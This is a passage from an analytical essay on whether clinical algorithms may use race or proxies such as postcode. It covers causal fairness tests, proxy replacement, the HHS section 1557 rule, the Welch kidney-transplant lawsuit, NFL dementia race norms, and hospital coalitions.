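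Nabi and Shpitser call the choice of which routes are fair a "domain specific issue". In one of their examples, a construction firm gives applicants a strength test, which men pass more often. They consider it fair for gender to affect hiring through this test because the job requires strength, but think the same test would be unfair for accountants. For the reoffending data, they assumed for illustration that prior convictions were a fair route. Anyone who thinks the police arrest Black people more readily for the same conduct would disagree, and would get a different model from the same data.

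Chiappa and Gillam use the case of graduate admissions at Berkeley, where women were rejected more often than men because they applied more often to departments with low admission rates. They say this effect of gender isn't unfair. A critic could ask why the departments that women preferred had so few places.

Later work divides the task in the same way. *Learning Optimal Fair Policies* (2018) does not argue for any particular choice of routes, and its method works with any routes whose effects can be estimated from the data. *Causal Evidentiary Governance for High-Risk Machine Learning Systems* (2026) leaves the choice to institutions. Labelling the routes still has some value, because a hospital that has to label the postcode route must say openly what it thinks postcode stands for.

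### Objections to the causal test

In the example, every correction takes away Denise's visit. Under the test, a hospital can judge the route by which race affected her score unacceptable even when the effect helps her. Nilforoshan, Gaebler and colleagues (2022) prove a general result of this kind in *Causal Conceptions of Fairness and their Consequences*. They consider a college whose stakeholders all value, to varying degrees, both students who graduate and a diverse class. For policies that satisfy the common causal definitions of fairness, there is almost always another available policy that every stakeholder would prefer. Counterfactual fairness does especially badly because it requires the college to admit all applicants with the same probability, whatever their qualifications.

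The proof doesn't directly cover hospitals, and some people object to certain causal pathways whatever the outcomes. But the proof is a strong reason to check outcomes before imposing a causal constraint.

It is also unclear what changing someone's race would mean. Nilforoshan and colleagues note that researchers can sometimes avoid the problem by changing only how a decision-maker perceives race, for instance by using a different name on a job application. The tests of language models do this with written cases, but researchers cannot do the same with the neighbourhood where a patient grew up.

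The diagram can also be wrong. If poverty affects both illness and the chance of returning to hospital, and the records don't include it, researchers may be unable to tell from the data how much of an effect came by each route. Nabi and Shpitser suggest measuring the missing factor or calculating limits on the effect. They prefer no solution for now to a correction that leaves the discrimination in place. *Auditing Path-Specific Fairness Across Causal Discovery Algorithms* (2026) compared a diagram that experts drew for a set of heart failure data with diagrams that algorithms inferred from the same data. Such comparisons can show where the diagrams differ, but the experts' diagram can be wrong too.

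### Replacing the proxy

The last proposal accepts a proxy only until someone can measure what it stands for. The main example is the cystatin C test for kidney function.

The Council of Medical Specialty Societies adds the example of neutrophils, a type of white blood cell. Many people with sub-Saharan African or Arabian heritage have low counts because of a harmless genetic variant. Doctors who applied the same normal range to everyone sent healthy Black patients for long and worrying investigations, so the harm came from ignoring ancestry. A blood test can identify the Duffy-null type, which goes with the variant, and a national initiative against unnecessary care now advises doctors to order it before investigating further. The test can indicate whether the variant explains an individual patient's low count, which neither race nor a single range for everyone could do.

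For the hypothetical hospital, replacing the feature would mean asking patients how they get their medicines and whether they can reach a clinic. The answers would distinguish a patient who has a car from a neighbour who doesn't. They would also help the hospital choose a remedy, because a patient who can't reach a pharmacy may need medicines delivered more than they need a nurse.

The proposal gives less guidance when nobody knows what the proxy stands for, or when the replacement captures only part of it. The Council of Medical Specialty Societies notes that doctors often lack information about patients' living conditions when they use an algorithm. If patients who seldom see a doctor have more blanks in their records, the replacement recreates the problem of missing family histories. A workable rule would specify how accurate and how widely available a new measure must be before the old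 one must be dropped.

Applied to the invented hospital, the tests give these verdicts:

| Test | May the model use postcode? |
|---|---|
| Forbid race | Yes, unless the ban extends to proxies |
| Calibration in each area | Yes |
| Equal error rates | No |
| Patient outcomes | Yes, if visits work in South |
| Causal justification | Only if the hospital labels the postcode route fair |
| Replacement | Yes, until the hospital can record access to medicines and clinics |

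### Whether accuracy should be enough

The philosopher Alex John London thinks people often demand too much explanation from AI systems. In *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions* (2019), he points out that doctors prescribed aspirin for decades before anyone understood how it worked, and still don't fully understand how lithium works. Medicine also has a long history of plausible theories that led to harmful treatments. He concludes that doctors should care more about whether researchers have validated a system for a specific task than about whether anyone can explain it.

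An explanation can make a model more convincing without making it safer. The muscle-mass theory behind the race factor in kidney function estimates and the reasons language models write for their answers are both examples, and they give his view some support.

The aspirin comparison has a weakness. Researchers tested aspirin by giving it to people and observing the results, but developers usually validate a prediction model by comparing its output with old records. The pneumonia models passed that test despite their mistake about asthma. London's standard would rule out using such a model for admissions, because nobody had validated it for that task. Read this way, his argument supports judging a model by patient outcomes and gives little support to a developer who has only a high C statistic.

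Another reply is that a validated model can become inaccurate when conditions change. If a pharmacy opens in South, the ten points for postcode may suddenly be wrong. A hospital would know to check them if it knew what postcode stands for, but would have to wait for errors to appear if it knew only that the model used to be accurate. Regular monitoring reduces this problem but can be slow to detect errors in a small group of patients.

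Bjerring and Busch raise a different objection in *Artificial Intelligence and Patient-Centered Decision-Making* (2021). Patients have a say in their treatment, and they can't weigh a recommendation properly if their doctor can't tell them what it is based on. An explanation matters more for a choice such as whether to attempt a vaginal birth than for a free nurse visit. Better accuracy wouldn't answer this objection, since the woman who learned that her race had lowered her score wanted to know the reason as well as the number.

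### Published criteria for keeping race

Several groups have published guidance on these choices. In 2023, a nine-member panel convened by AHRQ and the National Institute on Minority Health and Health Disparities issued five principles, which Chin, Afsar-Manesh and colleagues, in *Guiding Principles to Address the Impact of Algorithm Bias*, set out:

1. Promote equity at every stage, from choosing the problem to retiring the algorithm.
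2. Make algorithms and their use transparent and explainable.
3. Involve patients and communities throughout, and earn their trust.
4. Identify fairness problems and trade-offs explicitly.
5. Hold people and organisations accountable for fair outcomes.

The panel's principles don't cover when a model may use race. The panel calls an algorithm unbiased if patients with the same score have the same basic needs, which is close to calibration, and the invented postcode model would meet that definition. The panel also advises developers to measure whether error rates are equal, a test the postcode model fails. It acknowledges that the definitions conflict and recommends aiming for equity in clinical outcomes or resource allocation, which comes closest to the outcomes test. In its second principle, the panel goes further than London would by asking for explanations that correctly reflect how a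 system reached its output.

A report by the Council of Medical Specialty Societies is more specific, saying that including race can be beneficial if it is part of a deliberate effort to reduce inequities and represents "true biological differences based on clinical evidence". Taken literally, the second condition would exclude the colorectal cancer model that used race to allow for missing family histories, because the difference it captured came at least partly from incomplete records. But the report also lists keeping race in an algorithm, or even adding it, as possible ways to improve equity, and says the best choice is likely to vary by algorithm.

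Speakers at the meeting behind the report suggested several tests. Aletha Maybank of the American Medical Association would look mainly at whether an algorithm advantages white people and disadvantages others. Neil Powe, a physician in San Francisco, asked what would replace race and whether the replacement could do more harm. Ashley Beecy of NewYork-Presbyterian described a postpartum depression model that performed equally well without race, so its developers left race out. Leaving race out in such cases is a sensible default, provided developers also check performance within each group.

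In *Four Imperatives for US Health Systems Governing Racial Bias* (*JMIR AI*, November 2026), Runquist writes for the executives who buy AI tools. The article includes an equity checklist to complete before a purchase, sample contract clauses, and criteria for retaining race or ancestry in a model. Checking for equity before the purchase is useful because a hospital has more power to demand information from a vendor before it signs. Runquist presents these materials as a way to apply existing frameworks, and notes that the evidence is most extensive on bias against Black patients and has gaps for other groups.

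### What researchers have to report

An evaluator can't apply any of these tests without information about the model and its data. Chin and colleagues complained in 2023 that the reporting guidelines of the time gave no concrete way to report on fairness. Three newer standards cover some of this ground:

- TRIPOD+AI (2024) is a 27-item checklist for studies that develop or test prediction models. It asks researchers to describe known health inequalities between groups, explain anything they did to make the model fairer, and report its performance in important subgroups.
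- PROBAST+AI (2025) helps reviewers judge such studies. Its questions cover the participants and data, the predictors, the outcome and the analysis, and reviewers use them to decide how far they can trust the results and whether these apply to their own patients.
- STANDING Together (2024) deals with the data sets behind medical AI. It asks the people who compile them to document who is included, who is missing and how attributes such as race were recorded. It asks developers to look for groups that a model may serve badly.

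The invented hospital could comply with all three standards and still use postcode. Its report would give the risks and error rates for each area and state that the target was death or return to hospital. If the target had been spending, a reviewer applying PROBAST+AI would have had a reason to object. None of the standards limits how unequal the errors may be or addresses whether living in South is an acceptable reason for a higher score.

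## Who decides: specialists, regulators, courts, hospitals and patients

Someone has to choose the test for whether a feature is acceptable before a hospital can apply it. In the United States, several groups have claimed that role, and their powers are very different. A specialist society can recommend an equation but can't impose it. A federal regulator can order a hospital to correct discrimination, and a court can award damages to a patient. A hospital can change its own software. Patients can refuse a treatment, but they rarely know which equation their doctor used.

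### Specialist societies

The kidney societies and the American Thoracic Society have no legal power over laboratories, but many hospitals won't act without them. The NYC Health Department's *NYC Coalition to End Racism in Clinical Algorithms (CERCA) Program Evaluation* (2025) describes two health systems that hesitated to change their lung equations until the thoracic society recommended it in 2023, when both immediately drew up plans.

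The city's health department and its partner hospitals had themselves lobbied the society. They met with it and published an open letter urging it to drop race, and the department counts the 2023 recommendation as a success for that campaign. The recommendation could still be right, since clinical leaders were among the signatories and may have had good arguments. But later studies found that the old and new lung references predict illness about equally well, so the decision probably didn't rest on the science alone.

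Specialists are the best judges of accuracy, because they know how to measure kidney function directly and which patients a study left out. They have less claim to decide how errors should be distributed among patients. The old kidney equation and its replacement err in opposite directions for Black patients, and training in kidney medicine doesn't teach which is fairer. The kidney task force partly addressed this by including patients among its members. The problem was harder for lung specialists, because their choice of reference values also affects firefighters' jobs and veterans' compensation.

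### The federal rule on decision support tools

Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act bans discrimination based on race, colour, national origin, sex, age or disability in health programmes that receive federal money. In May 2024, the Office for Civil Rights at the US Department of Health and Human Services issued a rule that applies this ban to clinical equations and AI (45 CFR 92.210).

eCFR's *Nondiscrimination in Health Programs or Activities* (2024) covers hospitals, insurers, medical practices and anyone else who runs a health programme with HHS funding, as well as HHS itself and the insurance exchanges set up under the Affordable Care Act. It defines a patient care decision support tool as anything, "automated or non-automated", that supports clinical decisions, which includes paper flowcharts as well as neural networks.

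The rule has three parts:

- Since 5 July 2024, these organisations must not discriminate through their use of such tools.
- Since 1 May 2025, they must make reasonable efforts to identify the tools they use that take race or another protected attribute as an input.
- Since the same date, they must make reasonable efforts to reduce the risk of discrimination from each tool they identify.

What counts as reasonable depends on the organisation. The office expects more from a large hospital with an IT department and a health equity officer than from a small practice. It also considers whether the hospital used the tool as its developer intended, what the developer disclosed, and whether the hospital has a process for evaluating its tools. Hospitals don't have to obtain training data from developers or tell patients which tools they use.

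The office didn't ban race as an input, but it calls race "highly suspect" and expects hospitals to justify it more carefully than age, which more often has a clinical purpose. The 2020 catalogue by Vyas and colleagues, a journal article that mostly described possible harms, helped put hospitals on legal notice because the office cites it and closely follows it in listing tools that may discriminate.

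HHS Office for Civil Rights' *Ensuring Nondiscrimination Through the Use of Artificial Intelligence and Other Emerging Technologies* (2025), a letter to health organisations, uses the old kidney equation as an example. A hospital could comply by switching to the 2021 version. If it kept the race factor, it would have to make reasonable efforts to ensure that Black patients got every referral they would have received without it. That would cancel the factor's effect on referrals, leaving little reason to keep it.

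This example also shows the limits of the office's expertise. The office states in the 2024 rule that the race factor makes Black patients wait for more advanced kidney failure before they get the same care. That is true only if the lower estimate is closer to their real kidney function, and the studies conflict on this. The office also recommends the 2021 equation without mentioning that the equation more than doubled the gap between the two groups' typical errors.

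### What a hospital has to look for

Many tools predict race, or reflect unequal care, without taking race as an input. The HHS Office for Civil Rights states that section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act bars discrimination through proxies, but it doesn't require hospitals to search for proxies, because there are too many possibilities. Hospitals need only be cautious with tools already known to use one.

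A search for clinical tools that use protected attributes will include most clinical equations, because they use age and sex, which are also protected.

| Tool | Protected attributes among its inputs | Must a hospital identify it? |
|---|---|---|
| FRAX, US version | Race, age and sex | Yes |
| 2021 kidney equation | Age and sex | Yes, but not because of race |
| Care-management algorithm that predicted cost | Age and sex | Yes, but not because of race |
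| X-ray model that takes only the image | None | Apparently not |

A hospital could therefore find the care-management algorithm in its search, justify the use of age and sex, and never discover that the algorithm disadvantaged Black patients by predicting cost. The search might miss the X-ray model, even though race can be inferred from its images almost perfectly. The general ban still applies to both tools, but someone would have to notice the problem before acting on it.

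The 2025 letter suggests one useful counterfactual test, checking whether a tool's output changes with the patient's recorded race. The test works for an equation with a race term or a language model given a written case, but it would have found nothing in the care-management algorithm.

The office excludes tools for billing, staffing and scheduling from the rule unless they affect clinical decisions. The National Health Law Program's *1557 Final Rule Protects Against Bias in Health Care Algorithms* points out that tools with no direct effect on clinical decisions may still discriminate unlawfully. For example, software that double-books patients predicted to miss appointments could make one group wait longer.

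### Enforcement since 2025

The identification duty took effect under a new administration. Around that time, the American College of Radiology warned its members that HHS's plans for enforcement were "less clear" because the department had taken down several online compliance resources and was reorganising.

In October 2025 a federal court in Mississippi struck down only the parts of the 2024 rule that extended sex discrimination to cover gender identity. A June 2026 Federal Register notice confirms that the other provisions remain in force, so section 92.210 still applies to hospitals. HHS announced on the same day that it would continue to enforce the protections against race discrimination.

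HHS doesn't appear to have announced a penalty or settlement over a race-adjusted tool under section 92.210. The closest precedent is its Office for Civil Rights' investigation of states' plans for rationing hospital care during the COVID-19 pandemic. Six states revised their plans after what the office describes as extensive technical help. The office may be handling complaints about equations just as quietly, but hospitals have no published decision from which to judge what is enough to comply.

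A wider policy change may matter more for AI. American law distinguishes between treating people differently because of their race and using a neutral rule that has unequal effects, which is called disparate impact. In April 2025 President Trump ordered federal agencies to move away from disparate-impact enforcement, and that December the Justice Department removed disparate impact from its own civil rights regulations. An equation that includes race can still be challenged, because it treats patients differently by race. The cost-based algorithm did not use race as an input, so a legal case against it would probably rest on its unequal effects.

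The same shift could threaten measures meant to help Black patients. For instance, only Black kidney transplant candidates can regain waiting time they lost under an earlier race-based rule. A regulator who objected to any different treatment by race might object to that correction too.

Other federal agencies regulate the products themselves. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reviews medical devices, including some software, before they go on sale, but the civil rights office notes that bias can appear after a device is in ordinary use. In January 2026 the FDA relaxed its guidance on decision support software, which lets more of this software reach doctors without review.

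In 2024 the federal health-IT office adopted a rule requiring developers of certified record systems to let hospitals see information about the decision tools they supplied, including whether those tools used race. The civil rights office counted on this information to help hospitals meet their own duties. In December 2025 the health-IT office proposed dropping much of the requirement for AI. Without that requirement, hospitals would still have to make reasonable efforts to find out about a tool's inputs, but they would depend more on the vendor's willingness to share them.

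### The European Union and Britain

The European Union's AI Act puts most of the burden on developers. It classes AI in many medical devices as high-risk and requires its developers to examine their training data for bias that could lead to discrimination. The US rule applies to the hospitals and insurers that use a tool. It also covers simple published formulas, many of which would not count as AI under the European law. European hospitals can't rely on the high-risk duties yet, because a 2026 amendment postponed them to December 2027 and August 2028.

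In Britain, the independent NHS Race and Health Observatory wants patients from diverse communities involved early in the development of AI for the health service. *Observatory urges race equity to be central to the future of AI* (2026) introduces its paper, which followed a national roundtable in July and appeared alongside a national commission's recommendations on regulating AI in healthcare. Early involvement would give patients a say before a developer has fixed what a model predicts and which inputs it uses, whereas American patients usually complain afterwards.

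### Kidney patients in court

Dexter Welch, a Black man in Tennessee, had a blood test in September 2011 that put his kidney function at 23 with the race factor and 19 without it. He began dialysis in 2018, and Vanderbilt University Medical Center put him on the transplant list the following year. In late 2023 the hospital found the old test result, and he received credit for another 2,417 days of waiting time. By then he had been inactive on the list for more than a year because of poor health, so he couldn't be offered a kidney.

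FindLaw's *Welch v. United Network for Organ Sharing* gives the federal court's ruling on his lawsuit. Welch sued the hospital and the United Network for Organ Sharing (UNOS), the non-profit organisation that managed the national list. His main claim relied on Title VI of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, which bans race discrimination in programmes that receive federal financial assistance. He had to prove three things:

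1. The defendant received federal financial assistance.
2. It discriminated intentionally.
3. The discrimination caused his loss.

The Title VI claim against UNOS failed on the first point because the government paid UNOS under a contract for services, which the court held was not assistance. The claim survived against the hospital, which had followed the UNOS policy allowing the race factor. The outcomes differed because of how the government paid UNOS, not because of whether the factor was justified.

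The most interesting issue is whether Vanderbilt intended to discriminate. Vanderbilt argued that it had applied an accepted medical standard in good faith. Welch replied that the factor applied to him only because he was Black, and that the defendants knew it had been criticized. Under the Supreme Court's test, a defendant must have acted at least partly "because of" the harm to a group, not merely "in spite of" it. That is hard to prove here because the developers of the race factor wanted to correct an error in the estimates. But the court hearing the case accepted that an official policy of discrimination, or deliberate indifference to known discrimination, could also be enough. It refused to decide the issue for either side before trial.

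Two similar cases were moving forward in February 2026. *Organ Donor Network Must Face Veteran's Waitlist Bias Suit* (Caulder, 2026) reported that a federal judge in Georgia had refused to dismiss a Black veteran's Title VI claim against UNOS. That claim could still fail. Welch's claim against UNOS also survived a motion to dismiss, but later failed when the court examined the contract. The Daily Journal's *Judge weighs class status in race-based kidney scoring suit* (2026) reported that a Los Angeles judge was considering whether a suit against UNOS and Cedars-Sinai could proceed as a class action for thousands of patients.

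Courts can establish what a hospital knew and when, and they can compensate a patient, which a new equation can't do. They are less suited to settling scientific questions because they depend on what the parties choose to dispute. For example, the Tennessee ruling cites Welch's complaint in describing the theory that Black people have more muscle as "now-debunked", but the French CT study suggests it may be partly right.

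Before patients can sue, they also have to find out that a tool used their race. Welch didn't find out until December 2023, when his surgeon told him about the added time. The defendants argued that he should have looked into it years earlier, but the court rejected this argument. The civil rights office calls disclosure good practice, but section 92.210 still doesn't require hospitals to tell patients when a tool uses race, so most patients in his position wouldn't know they had anything to complain about.

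Private Title VI suits can succeed only against intentional discrimination. A patient harmed by an algorithm that doesn't use race would therefore struggle to bring one, and would have to rely on the government, which has been retreating from such cases.

### Race norms in the NFL settlement

The National Football League's settlement with retired players over brain injuries raised the same problem as the lung references. Doctors assessed dementia claims with tests of memory and thinking and compared each player's score with a norm. Many used separate norms for Black and white people.

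In an invented example, white men of a certain age and education average 50 on a test and Black men average 44, with a standard deviation of 10 in each group. A player who scores 34 is 1.6 standard deviations below the white norm but 1.0 below the Black norm. If compensation requires a score at least 1.5 standard deviations below the norm, he gets paid only if he is white.

Neuropsychologists used these race norms because Black Americans have often had worse schooling, and a single norm could lead doctors to diagnose dementia in healthy people. But a compensation claim depends on how much cognitive ability a player has lost, and a race norm gives only a guess at his score before the injuries.

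Two Black retired players, Kevin Henry and Najeh Davenport, sued in August 2020. The league replied that the settlement left the choice of norm to the doctor. Judge Anita Brody dismissed their suit in March 2021 but sent the league and the players' lawyers to mediation. A year later she approved an agreement to stop using race. The Associated Press reported in August 2022 that, of the first 646 Black players whose tests had been rescored, 61 now qualified for dementia awards and nearly 250 more for further testing and treatment.

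This case was easier for the court to resolve than the kidney cases because the league could pay a Black player more without paying another player less, whereas a kidney that goes to one patient can't go to another. The agreement didn't settle which norm is best for diagnosing dementia in a clinic, where a false diagnosis does harm and brings no payment.

### Local coalitions of hospitals

A national recommendation takes effect only when hospitals update software, retrain staff and sometimes buy new machines. New York City's health department set up a coalition in 2021 to help hospitals make these changes. By 2023 the coalition had ten health systems, including some of the largest in the city, and six of the ten served patients regardless of their ability to pay. Each had agreed to stop using race in at least one of three tools.

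The NYC Health Department found very uneven progress by November 2023:

| Tool | Health systems working on it | Progress |
|---|---|---|
| Kidney equation | 6 | All 6 had adopted a race-neutral equation |
| Lung reference | 3 | 1 had changed at least one hospital, and 2 were planning to |
| Calculator for vaginal birth after a caesarean | 7 | None used the old version, and 3 had built the new one into their records |

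The kidney equation was the easiest to change because a laboratory could just replace the formula. Changing lung testing often required expensive new spirometers, which were hardest to afford for hospitals that depend on Medicaid payments. Some hospitals rejected both the original birth calculator and its replacement. Two of these hospitals discouraged doctors from using the replacement, and staff were concerned that inputs such as body mass index could still disadvantage Black and Hispanic women. Those hospitals worked instead on how doctors counsel patients.

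Staff shortages slowed all of this work, and doctors seldom got paid time for it. Two of the original 11 health systems left because they couldn't keep up with the meetings and paperwork.

The coalition's evaluation shows more about changes in software than about patients' health. Most members were still studying the effects in late 2023, and those who shared results mostly gave anecdotes. Two health systems reported fewer caesareans overall since they began the work, but they had no comparison group. Fewer than half of the coalition's individual members answered the survey, and those who did were probably the most enthusiastic.

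The health department founded the coalition to end race adjustment, and members pledged to do so when they joined. That helped them act quickly, but the coalition wasn't designed to decide whether a tool should include race. It is therefore poorly suited to notice a case like the colorectal cancer model, in which adding race sent more Black patients for screening.

In Philadelphia, Seun Ross, who leads health equity work at the insurer Independence Blue Cross, started the effort to remove race from clinical tools. AONL's *Health systems remove race from clinical algorithms* (2024) reports that 12 health systems agreed to do so for four tools. After they changed the kidney equation, 721 patients moved onto or up the transplant list, and 63 of them received a kidney in 2023. But the national ban on the old equation and the correction of waiting times were already in force, so many of these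 patients would have benefited without this effort.

Local groups are better placed than national ones to find out why a hospital hasn't switched to a new equation. It may have an old spirometer, or a doctor who has never heard of the new calculator. But local groups can't fix an equation that is wrong everywhere, and when each one decides separately, a patient's result may depend on which city they live in.

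### What patients know and want

Researchers have tested clinical tools that use race much more often than they have asked patients about them. In a study in the *Journal of General Internal Medicine*, Insa Schmidt and colleagues interviewed 23 adults, 15 of whom identified as Black, at a Boston hospital that serves many poor patients. Most participants hadn't known that clinical equations used race, and most rejected the practice when they learned of it. Some also described racism from medical staff and a deep mistrust of the health system.

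These interviews support the critics' argument that race adjustment can damage trust. But interviews with 23 people at one hospital can't show how common the view is, or how strongly people would hold it if dropping race made their own results less accurate. A more useful survey would show patients the errors of both kidney equations, including those for their own group, and ask which equation they would want their doctor to use. No large survey or citizens' panel seems to have done this.

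Even the coalitions involved patients late. In New York, 81% of the teams working on a tool submitted a plan to evaluate the change, but only 44% submitted one to engage patients. The health department has since set up community advisory boards.

The changes were also difficult to explain. One patient refused to believe that a lower kidney estimate could be good for her and accepted the change only after several visits. Her doubt was reasonable, because a lower estimate indicates worse kidney function, and whether it helps her depends on how her doctor responds to it.

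### Expert, democratic and patient authority

Experts have the strongest claim to decide when the dispute is about facts. Voters can't tell from experience whether an equation overestimates kidney function, and a patient who is told the wrong number may be harmed without noticing. But experts can agree on the measurements and still disagree about what to do. Williams and the kidney task force had much of the same evidence but reached opposite conclusions, partly because they weighed accuracy differently against other aims.

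The democratic argument is based on scarcity. When a hospital gives a kidney to one patient, others wait longer, including people who have never met the doctor and had no say in the decision. A public body can hear from all of them, publish its rules and answer for the results. The committees that restored kidney waiting time did some of this, and made the policy compulsory after the public asked them to.

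Democratic control carries two risks. A minority can be outvoted, just as an equation's overall accuracy can hide its errors for a small group. Policy can also shift with elections. The civil rights office sent hospitals its detailed letter in January 2025, ten days before a new president took office, and within months hospitals no longer knew how seriously the government would enforce the rule. Hospitals need years to change equipment and study the results, so they can't easily keep up with such shifts.

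Patients have the best claim to decide when the decision mainly affects them. A woman choosing between labour and another caesarean bears most of the consequences, and may value avoiding surgery more than her doctor does. Her doctor could show her the predictions made with and without race, explain why they differ, and let her decide how much weight to give each.

Letting patients choose the equation works less well when the result affects other people. A man who wants to be a firefighter benefits from a reference equation that makes his lungs look healthy, and may benefit from one that makes them look impaired if he later claims disability pay. Many patients would reasonably choose whichever equation got them what they wanted. For transplants, that would move patients who chose badly or didn't know they had a choice down the waiting list.

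I think the decision should be divided. Specialists can measure each equation's errors in every patient group and publish them. A public body can decide how to distribute the errors when treatment is scarce, and patients can decide how to use a prediction about their own care. The division isn't always clean, because specialists also make value judgements when they choose what to measure. But dividing the decision would at least stop a society from presenting a choice about fairness as a purely technical finding.

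### The objection to leaving it to developers

If nobody else decides, the developer chooses the model's target, its inputs and usually a suggested threshold, and a hospital that buys the product gets those choices with it. The company behind the care-management algorithm chose to predict cost, and that choice affected patients at every hospital that used the product.

Developers have some claim to the decision. They know the model best and can compare its performance across many hospitals, which a small clinic can't do. They can also correct a fault for every customer at once.

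Developers answer to customers, who may want something different from what patients need. An insurer may be satisfied with an algorithm that accurately forecasts spending. Patients who miss out on extra care because of the algorithm usually don't know it exists.

In comments on the 2024 rule, doctors' groups and others argued that hospitals shouldn't be liable for faults in tools they can't inspect. One commenter wanted manufacturers to be strictly liable instead. The HHS Office for Civil Rights replied that each organisation is responsible for its own use of a tool, whatever the developer's liability. A developer has duties under the rule only if section 1557 also covers it, for instance because it receives HHS funding. The developer may therefore have the fewest duties under the rule despite knowing the most about the model.

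Runquist argues that the executives who buy AI have the most direct leverage over it, and considers how well his approach can work as federal requirements narrow. A large hospital group can probably insist on seeing how a model performs for each racial group, but a rural clinic has less bargaining power. Runquist suggests a separate, tiered approach for small health systems and those that serve many poor patients.

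According to the California Health Care Foundation, old race-based tools stay in use even where few people defend them because clinicians, vendors, specialist societies and insurers each control part of the process and no one takes charge. The foundation supports a statewide body that would pass hospitals' findings to the specialist societies for checking and get vendors and insurers to follow the same standards.
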